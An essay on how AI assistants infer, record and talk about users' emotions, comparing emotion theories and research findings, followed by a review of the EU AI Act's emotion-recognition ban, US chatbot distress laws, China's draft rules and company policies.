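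The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the labelling studies, people named their own feelings, and in the suggestion studies, nobody directly told participants what they felt. A basic emotion theorist could also accept all these results, because naming a feeling may redirect attention, or supply a new appraisal that triggers a new emotion, without having created the original one. The evidence does support the claim that words can make feelings more or less unpleasant, so an assistant can't assume that it is merely describing them.

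### When people believe the machine

A suggested label will do more harm if people trust it over their own judgement. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, had people write about emotional experiences while a program appeared to rate how positive or negative their writing was. The ratings were random, but many participants came to trust them and found reasons to believe them. The study relied on interviews and observation, so it is better evidence of how people persuade themselves to trust such a system than of how often they do.

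False information about their own bodies can also change how people feel. Costa and colleagues (2016) built EmotionCheck, a wristband that produced a slow, steady vibration during a stressful task. People who believed the vibration was their own heartbeat reported less anxiety. A false reading of a fast pulse could presumably increase anxiety.

Neither experiment shows whether people defer to a chatbot that contradicts them about a feeling they have already named. But language models write well, so a model's label can sound more convincing than the person's own, as it often did to the expert coders in *Fluent but Unfeeling*.

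Researchers could test whether people defer to an assistant's label for their feelings. They could ask people to describe their feelings after an upsetting event, show them an accurate label, a plausible but wrong one, or none, and ask again an hour later. If people's descriptions moved towards the wrong label, that would show deference. Researchers would also need to measure behaviour or bodily responses to tell whether the feeling had changed or only the word for it.

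## What a model should record, assume and say about a feeling

Suppose a user types "My manager moved the deadline again. It's fine." The user doesn't say whether the deadline is now earlier or later, which probably matters more than the tone of the message. The user may be annoyed at losing three days or delighted to gain three weeks. "Again" can be a complaint or a statement of fact, and "It's fine" can be sincere, polite or resigned.

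A developer could choose among six formats for what the assistant records about the user's feelings. The table shows what each might contain, the reply it might lead to, and what changes when the user adds "I'm actually relieved". The replies and percentages are only illustrations.

| Format | Record | Reply | After "I'm actually relieved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Annoyed | "How frustrating. Do you want help pushing back?" | "Relieved" replaces "annoyed" |
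| Valence and arousal | Slightly unpleasant, fairly calm | "That sounds tiresome. What would help?" | Pleasant, fairly calm |
| Appraisals | Manager responsible; not the first time; effect on the user unknown | "Does that give you more time or less?" | The change probably helps the user; new date still unknown |
| Several readings with probabilities | Resigned 35%, annoyed 30%, no particular feeling 20%, relieved 10%, something else 5% | "Shall we rework your plan for the new date?" | Relieved 85%, everything else 15% |
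| The user's own words | "moved the deadline again"; "It's fine" | "OK. What's the new date?" | Adds "actually relieved" |
| No inference | Nothing about feelings | "Would you like to update your schedule?" | "Good. Would you like to update your schedule?" |

### Labels and numbers

A single label is easy to store and check. It suits early basic emotion theory, in which the user is in one of a few distinct states. But a label such as "annoyed" leaves out the circumstances, such as a manager or a deadline, and how unsure the model was. If "relieved" later replaces "annoyed", the record doesn't show whether the first guess was wrong or the user's feelings changed.

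A model can't reliably infer what an emotion label leaves out. Yeo and Jaidka told four models which emotion a player in a prisoner's dilemma felt and asked what had happened. The models tended to link both anger and disappointment to cooperating with someone who then defected, and they struggled to work out whom the player held responsible. If an assistant stores only that a user was "annoyed", it could later help them complain about the wrong person.

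A model that records only valence and arousal doesn't have to choose between annoyance and resignation. But relief and contentment can both be pleasant and calm, so the two numbers don't show that something had been worrying the user. Neither theory supports recording only these two numbers.

This format does have the advantage that researchers have tested it against people's own ratings. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to use American service workers' writing to predict how they rated their feelings. The entry's predictions correlated with the workers' ratings at .67 for valence and .55 for arousal, though the arousal result depended largely on workers whose earlier ratings the model had seen. Asking a model for emotion words and converting them to numbers worked at least as well as asking for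 numbers directly.

Teams in the competition also had to predict how each worker's next rating would differ from the last. A simple program that used only the previous rating reached a correlation of .62 with the actual change in valence, but adding the text lowered this to .43. The previous rating probably predicts the change well partly because someone who has just chosen the highest rating can only stay there or go down. Still, a person's latest self-rating may be a better guide to their next mood than their latest message.

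### How appraisal theory works

Appraisal theorists think emotions come from how people evaluate events, which explains why the same event can please one person and anger another. Klaus Scherer's component process model is one of the most detailed versions. In this model, people evaluate an event through a series of checks, automatically or deliberately, and each check builds on the one before (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, 2019). *The role of interest in the transmission of social values* quotes Scherer's four main questions. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* lists more specific questions within them, such as what caused the event and whether it matches expectations.

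| Check | What the person evaluates | What the message reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is this new, pleasant or important to me? | It was worth mentioning, and it isn't new |
| Implications | What caused it, did I expect it, and does it help or hinder me? | The manager caused it; whether it helps is unclear |
| Coping potential | Can I control the consequences or adjust to them? | "It's fine" suggests that the user can adjust |
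| Normative significance | Does it fit my standards and my view of myself? | "Again" may hint that the user finds it unfair |

The emotion depends on the combination of answers. A user who has less time, blames the manager and thinks the change unfair is likely to be angry. Relief is more likely if the user has more time, even though the manager is still responsible. Knowing whether the user has more or less time could therefore help distinguish annoyance from relief, and the user can say which without discussing feelings.

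Scherer's model also predicts how each check moves the face, whereas in Ekman's account a single program produces the whole expression. When the van swerves in front of the driver, its suddenness should raise her brows and drop her jaw, the obstruction should lower her brows and tighten her lips, and her lack of control should stretch her lips sideways. Scherer and colleagues filmed 20 actors who tried to feel and express 13 emotions. The actors made many of the predicted movements, and observers relied on similar movements to identify the emotions. But the researchers estimated the appraisals from the usual meanings of the emotion words, so the study can't show that appraisals produced the movements.

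The supplement to Barrett and colleagues' review places theories in which appraisals cause emotions, such as Scherer's, between basic emotion theory and constructionism, because different patterns of appraisal could produce the same emotion. It adds that researchers have hardly explored this variation. According to *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*, Scherer and his colleague Moors think people can have an emotion without categorising it, which constructionists deny. A developer can record appraisals without settling whether they cause emotions, because "the user holds the manager responsible" can be true either way.

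*The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* reports a study in which people repeatedly rated events and their own feelings. After judging an event advantageous, people tended to feel more pleasant by the next report. They also felt more pleasant and calmer after events they thought someone else had caused, which the researchers hadn't specifically predicted. A model therefore shouldn't infer that a person is angry just because they think someone else caused an event.

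### Prompting language models with appraisals

Developers can put appraisal theory into a prompt by having the model answer questions, such as who is responsible, before it names an emotion. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Belay, Ameer and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on texts in 11 languages. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100, measured against outside annotators' labels.

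| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Appraisal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.5 | 59.5 |
| Mistral-123B | 40.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.2 | 56.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.5 | 62.2 |

The three models that already did well gained less than one point. Gemma gained so much mainly because it did strangely badly with the ordinary prompt. In Spanish, for example, it scored 20.8, while three of the other four models scored above 75. Appraisal questions also made Gemma and Mistral worse at judging how intense an emotion was. A prompt that had the model first estimate arousal from punctuation, capitals and wording worked better for judging intensity.

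A model can also list sensible appraisals and then choose a label they don't support. In one text, the writer complains that Teresa thinks the writer's rapport with some bartenders is imaginary. Annotators labeled the text with anger, fear and sadness, and GPT-5-mini chose the same three labels after answering the appraisal questions. But it had rated the writer's ability to cope as moderate to high, which is a reason to doubt the fear label. Belay and colleagues caution that these explanations are not validated accounts of the model's internal reasoning.

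In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested appraisal prompts against people's own reports. For two weeks, 19 people used PAIR, an emotional-support chatbot, in 1,093 sessions. They described an event and rated their feelings before seeing PAIR's estimate. On a nine-point scale, its estimates of valence were off by an average of 1.20 points. The same model without the appraisal steps was off by 1.33, and a program based on a list of emotional words was off by 1.68. PAIR did much worse on arousal, and its estimates correlated with people's ratings at only .24. Eight participants said it recognised the general feeling but misjudged its strength. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad."

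More elaborate reasoning can introduce new mistakes. Before the study, Quan and colleagues compared prompts on 30 real events. A prompt that combined appraisals with bodily reactions and memories worked best when an event involved several troubles at once, but with simple events it led the model to invent links to the person's past. *Too Categorical to be Human* describes a different problem. Models rated unpleasant situations as less unpleasant and less effortful when the prompt presented them as happening to someone else than when it asked the models to imagine being there. This could affect assistants, which always read about someone else's situation.

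Sun and colleagues found that models did better when they were given the writer's own appraisals, and sometimes did worse when they generated the appraisals themselves. For the deadline message, the assistant would therefore do better to ask whether the user has more time instead of reasoning at length about it. Even if the user says "I'm actually relieved", the assistant shouldn't record that the deadline moved later, because the user might be relieved that an earlier date will end a miserable project sooner.

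### Several readings, the user's words, or nothing

A set of probabilities keeps "relieved" available from the start. Suppose a relieved user has a 50 percent chance of writing "I'm actually relieved", and anyone else has a 1 percent chance. If the probability of relief was 10 percent before, it becomes

.10 × .50 / (.10 × .50 + .90 × .01) = .85

The remaining 15 percent covers people who are joking, hiding what they feel or mistaken about it.

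Probabilities can obscure the difference between uncertainty and mixed feelings. "Relieved 50%, annoyed 50%" could mean that the user feels one or the other, or both at once. Cowen and Keltner's profiles of twenty or more emotions allow for mixed feelings, so they suit the revised basic emotion theory, but they aren't probabilities. A developer can avoid the confusion by giving each description a separate probability of being true, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 100 percent.

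Constructionists have the strongest reason to keep the user's own words, because they think a person's concepts help create the emotion. Basic emotion theorists can treat the words as evidence of the emotion. But companies can't easily compare quotations across users, and a quotation may contain more private detail than a label. A quotation also may not describe the feeling, since a user who says "It's fine" may only be describing the situation.

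Recording nothing about feelings is a sensible default for a calendar app, and it fits Fridlund's view that people's signals serve to influence what happens next. Recording "neutral" is different because it is a claim about the user. The main drawback of recording nothing is that the assistant may miss a change in how the user feels from one week to the next.

Most assistants would do best to record the user's words and note the missing fact, for example "manager moved the deadline again; unclear whether earlier or later". An emotion label would add little to that record.

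### What to say and when to ask

An assistant should usually mention what the user wrote before suggesting what the user feels. The user can check "You said this has happened before", while "You're frustrated" skips to a conclusion. But restating the obvious can be irritating. One PAIR participant said that when PAIR presented an obvious restatement as insight, it "felt like it was provoking me". Guessing at a feeling can also help. Fourteen of the 19 participants described times when PAIR had inferred a feeling or its cause without explicit emotion words, and some valued this because they hadn't found the words themselves.

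A model should word a guess about a feeling as a guess, for example "That could be annoying, or maybe it's a relief". *Emotional Acknowledgment* (Yu, Berg and Zlatev, 2021) gives developers a reason to be less cautious about voicing such guesses. In six studies, people put more trust in someone who acknowledged emotions with remarks such as "You seem upset". Mistaking a positive emotion for a negative one still earned more trust than saying nothing, but the reverse mistake did not. According to a summary from Stanford's business school, the research included a field study of hospital employees and experiments with videos of two actors in a workplace break room.

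Telling the relieved user "You seem upset" might therefore make an assistant seem more trustworthy. But Yu, Berg and Zlatev think acknowledgement builds trust because it suggests a willingness to spend time and effort on someone. Expressing sympathy takes an assistant almost no effort, so the effect may not carry over. If wrong guesses do earn trust, that is another reason to guess carefully, because users may come to believe the wrong guesses.

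Users' ratings may not reveal a model's wrong guesses. PAIR's users gave it an average of 5.45 out of 7 for understanding them, but these ratings were almost unrelated to how far off its estimates were, partly because nearly all the ratings were high and users never saw the estimates.

Often the assistant doesn't need to know which reading is right. An offer to rework the schedule could help a user who is annoyed, resigned or relieved. The assistant should ask when different readings call for different replies. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the user wants to vent and a 40 percent chance that they want a new plan, and the wrong reply does 5 units of harm. The expected harm is .4 × 5 = 2 units from listening and .6 × 5 = 3 units from planning. A question that settles the matter is worth asking if it does less than 2 units of harm.

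People tend to learn more about each other by asking than by imagining. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 24 experiments in which trying to imagine another person's perspective did not reliably improve people's judgements of emotions, lies or preferences. In a final experiment with 104 couples, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion questions. Those who used any method they liked got an average of 4.9 exactly right, and those who imagined a day in their partner's life got 4.0. Those who first spent five minutes asking their partner about all the opinions got 8.6, though they believed they had got 14.8. The experiment tested people predicting opinions, not language models inferring feelings, but it gives reason to doubt that telling a model to "imagine how the user feels" can replace asking the user.

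The best question for a model to ask may be about the event. *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* reports five experiments in which people predicted a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. They were much more accurate after seeing the pictures than after watching the stranger's face, but they overestimated how much they had learned from the face. For the deadline message, "More time or less?" is short, easy to answer and likely to be more informative than "How does that make you feel?"

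### Tiresome questions, hidden feelings and emergencies

An assistant that kept asking questions would soon become tiresome. Fourteen of PAIR's 19 users said its follow-up questions helped it reach an accurate interpretation, but they had volunteered for the study and were paid, and one still said, "sometimes you just want something to listen to you." An assistant can reduce the burden by combining a question with help, as in "I can move your tasks to the new date. What is it?"

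Another objection is that people misjudge their feelings or hide them, often by saying "It's fine". Eyal and colleagues accept that people can be wrong when they explain their own mental processes or feel pressure to give a certain answer, but argue that reports of conscious beliefs and emotions are still the best predictors of behaviour. Observers aren't necessarily better judges. In an airport study that Scherer and colleagues describe, passengers with lost luggage rated their own moods. Smiles that count as genuine under Ekman's criteria were strongly related to how good-humoured the baggage agents thought the passengers were, but only weakly to the passengers' own ratings.

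The assistant can act on a user's report of a feeling while staying open to later evidence against it. If the user says "I'm actually relieved", it can drop the sympathy and help with the schedule. If the user later complains about the same manager, it can ask whether the changes are causing problems.

In an emergency, an assistant may not have time to find out exactly what someone feels. Suppose the user had written "It's fine, I won't be around by then anyway." This could refer to a new job, a holiday or suicide. Missing a suicidal user would be so harmful that the assistant should ask directly about suicide and show a helpline number even if the probability is low. It doesn't need to label the user "despairing" first. A user who reports feeling cheerful may also be in physical danger, as the Tylenol example shows.

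### What to keep for the next conversation

A stored note such as "resents manager" presents one guess as a trait. A safer note would be "4 December: said the manager had moved a deadline again, then said they were relieved." This includes a date and a source, without any claim about the user's character.

Stored details about a user can change how a model interprets feelings. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models the same emotional scenarios with different user profiles. The models' interpretations changed with the profile, and several of the stronger models were more accurate for users with advantaged profiles. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that details such as age, occupation and disability changed the reasoning of four models even when their answers still seemed plausible, so users would have trouble noticing the change. Both studies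 tested facts about people, not stored moods, but a note such as "easily upset" could plausibly have a similar effect.

A model can also base new guesses on its earlier ones. Hryhoryeva and colleagues gradually replaced workers' own ratings in the prompt with the model's predictions. The correlation for valence fell only from .65 to .64, but they suspect that errors were accumulating.

Forgetting everything causes problems too. Twelve PAIR users said it had forgotten something they had told it, and nine said their corrections didn't last or they had stopped making them. PAIR also remembered some things too rigidly, treating one user's problem from three days earlier as current and another's occasional activities as habits. An assistant should therefore keep corrections and dated statements, and let users inspect and delete them. If a user mentions a moved deadline every week for two months,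 the dated statements will show the pattern.

The assistant also has to judge when a memory is relevant. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found that models often use remembered preferences irrationally. Their method has the model reason about whether a memory applies, and it resolved 80 percent of the bad cases they observed in a large commercial assistant.

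### Which rules depend on the theory

Both theories support all six rules, but for different reasons.

| Rule | Basic emotion theory | Theory of constructed emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sign before the state | One sign is weak evidence of a state | A sign has no emotional meaning apart from its setting |
| Let the person's own account revise the guess | Usually, unless several other signs conflict with it | Almost always, if the account is sincere |
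| Act on needs that hold under several readings | The model may not detect the state correctly | The same signs can occur in many emotions |
| Ask when the readings call for different replies | The person has evidence the assistant lacks | The same, but a leading question may shape the emotion |
| State a guess as a guess | The guess may be wrong | The guess may be wrong, or may help to make itself true |
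| Don't store a momentary inference as a trait | Emotions usually last seconds | Each instance depends on its situation |

Constructionists therefore have an extra reason to prefer an open question such as "How do you feel about it?" to "Are you frustrated?"

The theories differ most over how far a sincere report should change an assistant's guess about what the user feels, as they did over the husband with the clenched teeth. But neither gives the assistant good grounds to answer "I'm actually relieved" with "No, you're angry". The assistant could easily be wrong, and the user would need the same help with the schedule either way.

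## What laws and company policies forbid and require

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or bodies. New York and California require some chatbots to respond when users express suicidal thoughts. Companies also set their own rules, which sometimes go further than the law.

### What the European ban covers

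Article 3 of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data, such as facial images, that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Article 5(1)(f) bans selling or using AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

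The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "workplace" to include job applicants, trainees and volunteers. A call centre may not track its employees' anger from their voices, but it may track its customers' anger, for example to help staff cope with difficult callers. Someone studying alone may use a language app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. An employer may use emotion recognition to train staff only if the human resources department never sees the results and the results do not affect anyone's job.

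The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. A therapeutic system must be a medical device with a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer can't use the medical exception to look for burnout or depression. It may monitor the stress of someone working with dangerous machines or chemicals, as long as it doesn't use the readings to judge performance.

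Some of the ban's limits are still unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, although the definition also covers intentions. The Commission thinks the ban covers both. If a court disagreed, an employer might be free to use an employee's face on video calls to predict whether they intend to resign. It is also unclear whether the ban applies to a program that mainly transcribes meetings but also infers emotions.

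### The scientific argument

Lawmakers explained the ban in Recital 44, one of the introductory passages that give the reasons for the Act. They expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and listed limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings. These are three of the four criteria in Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review, in almost the same words. The recital doesn't cite the review, but a footnote in the Commission's guidelines cites it indirectly, through an American Civil Liberties Union article.

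The missing criterion is validity, or evidence that people are in the state the system reports. The omission matters because software can agree with annotators everywhere and still be wrong about what people feel.

The ban also covers more than the review, which was about faces. The research on heart rate and breathing gives lawmakers fair grounds for including the body. But the scientific argument applies equally to typed text, which the ban leaves out, because strangers often misjudge what a writer felt. The argument also doesn't explain why the law protects a cashier's face but not a customer's, since a customer's face is no easier to read.

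The recital's other argument explains this better. Employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, and the monitoring is intrusive. An employee can't easily refuse, and could miss a promotion because of a wrong reading. This argument would still hold if the technology improved, because software that read employees accurately would intrude on them even more.

Lawmakers took the Act's objections from the constructionists but, whether or not they meant to, took most of its vocabulary from basic emotion theory. Recital 18 gives eleven examples of emotions, including anger, disgust, contempt, embarrassment and amusement, and all eleven appear in at least one of Ekman's lists. The examples leave out fear, but the European Commission says they aren't exhaustive.

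### A smile is not happiness

The Commission distinguishes between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion from it. A broadcaster can use software to count how often its newsreaders smile without this being emotion recognition, but a shop is using emotion recognition if its software infers from a frown, or from the lack of a smile, that an employee is unhappy. The ban still applies if an employer calls the result an "angry attitude".

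This matches the difference between coding a facial movement and interpreting it, and both theories of emotion can accept it. But it gives employees only limited protection, because a manager who can't lawfully buy a happiness score could still receive a count of smiles and draw the same conclusion. The Commission says that expressions fall under the ban when a system uses them to infer emotions, but it doesn't explain whether the ban applies when software counts the expressions and a person infers the emotion.

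Physical states such as pain and fatigue are also outside the definition, so a system is allowed to warn a pilot who seems tired. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that software can separate these states neatly from emotions, and notes that the law doesn't say whether a mood counts as an emotion. Constructionists would add that the same bodily signals can occur in tiredness or sadness, so a sensor can't distinguish a state the definition covers from one it excludes.

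### Why most typed text falls outside the ban

The ban refers to "AI systems to infer emotions" and doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads it together with the definition in Article 3, so it applies only to inferences from biometric data. It covers a program that infers emotion from a person's typing rhythm, but not one that infers it from the words of an article. An employer's assistant could therefore infer annoyance from the words "fine, whatever, just fix it", but not from how fast the employee typed them. A voice assistant could presumably use the transcript, but not the employee's tone of voice.

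An employer could run a sentiment program over its staff's emails without breaching Article 5(1)(f), though other rules might still restrict it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists AI tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses, and data protection law also applies. In 2022, before the ban existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices.

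Data protection law defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act, covering only data that can identify a particular person. The Commission applies the AI Act's broader definition to the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under another recital, the term should be interpreted in the light of data protection law. If courts adopted the narrower definition, the ban would not cover many systems that analyze a person's face but cannot identify them.

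### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

The Act classifies emotion recognition that it doesn't ban as high-risk and subjects it to duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin.

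Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform everyone exposed to it, no later than their first exposure. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty. Lawful uses to detect, prevent or investigate crime are exempt. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
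| A broadcaster counts its newsreaders' smiles | Not emotion recognition |
| A supermarket uses cameras to track whether its staff are happy | Illegal |
| An online exam system infers students' anxiety from their eye movements | Illegal |
| A call centre infers customers' anger from their voices | Outside the ban, but customers must be told; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| A program infers the tone of an article from its words | Outside the definition |

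The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give an example of a suitable notice: a message, shown before a computer game starts, that the game records the player's face, "capturing their emotions". The notice doesn't have to state the purpose, although data protection law may separately require that. Giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful.

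The Commission's example is worded as if the software works as its makers claim. A player who reads it will learn about the camera but may also conclude that the game can detect how they feel. "This game records your face and guesses at your emotions" would be more accurate without being longer.

Makers of wearables may face the high-risk duties too. Heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems include smartwatches that use data such as heart rate to detect feelings. A watch that reported only a faster pulse would presumably avoid these duties, so its maker has a legal reason to report the physical sign without naming an emotion.

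### Laws that require chatbots to notice distress

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses, and must refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The law's definition of emotion recognition includes text, unlike the EU's.

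Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break.

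From July 2027, California's operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Crisis detectors raise many false alarms, so a high count could mean that many people were in danger or that the detector flags too readily. The count also leaves out people the detector missed.

Both laws cover chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with a user, and exclude those used only for purposes such as customer service. They would probably exempt a spreadsheet helper but might cover a general assistant that remembers its users and chats about their lives.

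China's internet regulator proposed much broader duties in draft measures published for comment in December 2025. The draft covers AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

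The American laws require operators to respond to something the user has expressed, which they can often detect from the words alone. Under the Chinese draft, providers would have to judge the user's emotional state and decide what counts as an extreme emotion.

### Do the two kinds of rule conflict?

A company can usually obey both the European ban and the American duties, because the ban covers biometric data in workplaces and schools, while the duties mainly concern what people tell a companion chatbot. For example, a chatbot that shows a helpline number after someone types that they want to die doesn't breach the ban, because it isn't using biometric data.

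A European university could face a conflict if it offered students a voice chatbot for emotional support. The chatbot could respond to a student who spoke of suicide, because it would be relying on words. If it inferred despair from the student's voice, the university would need the medical or safety exception. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks detecting suicidal intentions in these settings could fall under the ban, and the Commission has ruled out using the exception to detect depression. The university might argue that a system aimed only at immediate danger to life meets the safety exception, but it would have to show that less intrusive methods wouldn't work.

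The Chinese draft is harder to combine with the European rules in a single product. A provider might analyse voices to assess users' emotions in China but have to switch the feature off for employers and schools in Europe, which is inconvenient but possible. The greater risk is that a company builds one detector to meet the strictest duty to notice users' emotions and leaves it running where no law requires it.

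### What companies have decided for themselves

In June 2022, before the EU adopted the AI Act, Microsoft announced that its Face service would no longer infer emotional states. It gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature. The company cited privacy, the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of emotions, and the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups. It also withdrew smile detection, although the EU would later treat a smile as an expression rather than an emotion. It kept some of these features for Seeing AI, its app for blind people and people with low vision.

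OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. The rule closely resembles the European ban but doesn't mention biometric data. A manager who pasted in employees' messages and asked which of them were angry would therefore seem to break OpenAI's rule, even though the European ban wouldn't apply.

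Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids customers to track a person's emotional state without consent. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It has no rule specifically about emotions, but this one could cover some of the same uses. All three policies allow an assistant to adapt to the person it is talking to, as Google's "affective dialog" setting does.

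The companies' instructions for their own models are closer to the laws on distress. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to care about users' wellbeing and to refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks the model to respond to a suicidal user with empathy and offer crisis resources. It also tells the model not to claim to know how the user feels.
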